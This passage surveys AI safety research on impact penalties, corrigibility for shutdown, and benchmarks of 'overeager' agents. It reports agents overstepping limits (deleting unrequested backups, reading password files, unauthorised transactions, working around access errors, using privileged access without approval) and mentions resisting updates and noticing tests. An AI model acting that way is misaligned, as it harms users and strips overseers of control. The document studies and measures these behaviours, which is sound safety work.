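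The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five values, with weights so far apart that no gain on a lower value can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the task utility lies between -1 and 1 and the smallest possible nonzero penalty is 0.01, the weight on low impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. The penalty then acts almost as a ban on measured impact. The proof also assumes that the agent always has an option with no measured impact, but an agent whose task requires changing its environment may not have one.

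In the basic version, the agent can't choose the no-op, which serves only as a reference point and by definition leaves the world as it is. The penalty therefore compares the agent's beliefs about the world before and after its action. In a world that changes by itself, the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause, such as a person eating the sushi. It doesn't count harm that the agent fails to foresee.

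Over many rounds, the weights must also prevent later rewards from outweighing a violation now. The designer can do this with larger weights only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, and sometimes γ must be much lower. At a γ of 0.3, a reward three rounds away counts for less than 3% of its value. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. The limit on the probability of failure contains a factor that grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a γ of 0.3, this factor is about 73,000 for ten rounds, so the errors in the agent's values and planning would have to be tiny for the limit to be useful.

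For language models, Nayebi suggests computing the AUP penalty from distances between the model's internal representations. He considers this workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but still unsolved for agents that use tools for hours and for open-ended actions such as writing code.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) also aims to make agents accept shutdown, but without an impact penalty. The agent can freely refuse any update, and its reward for an action is the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It therefore has no reason to spend effort preventing updates. This could replace AUP as protection for an off switch, but it doesn't discourage other side effects, such as breaking a vase.

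### The authorised task as the reference point

In late 2026, evaluations of language-model agents mostly measure unrequested actions against the task the user authorised, not against inaction. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action overeager if it is outside what the user's request allows, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads sensitive data. The two reference points often disagree:

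| What the agent does | Compared with inaction | Compared with the authorised task |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes 1,000 old files, as the user asked | large change | within scope |
| Also deletes one backup that nobody mentioned | small extra change | out of scope |
| Reads a password file it doesn't need | no change to any file | out of scope |
| Stops without finishing | no change | within scope |

Measuring an agent's impact against its task requires a list of permitted changes, which impact penalties were meant to avoid, and including that list in the request changes how the agent behaves. Qu and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of identical tasks, with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The rate of overeager behaviour was 0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. The rate also varied with the surrounding software. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,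 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, and the product with the lowest rates was the one that asks before continuing.

Caldwell (2026), in *ScopeBench*, tested agents under more pressure, with 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the stated limits. The eight models kept to those limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. A model acting as judge found 331 violations that automatic checks missed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also records which object an agent changed and which authorisation rule it broke, which helps show whether the agent picked the wrong item, did more than the user asked or acted before resolving an ambiguity.

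Developers use the same standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its GPT-6 Astra model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the rates for workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, each of which has a safe way to finish:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
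|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0% |

In another test, the model encountered a barrier it should have respected, such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It also warns that a score of zero doesn't prove that a model will respect every limit elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested. In simulated internal coding work, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

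OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions during training as well, so the authorised task now partly serves as the baseline in a real penalty. This reference point doesn't depend on a forecast of what would happen otherwise. An agent whose task is to lay a cable has no permission to fell an orchard, even if a contractor was already going to fell it. But a developer who wants the orchard felled can still avoid the penalty by writing the felling into the task, instead of booking a contractor to change the forecast.
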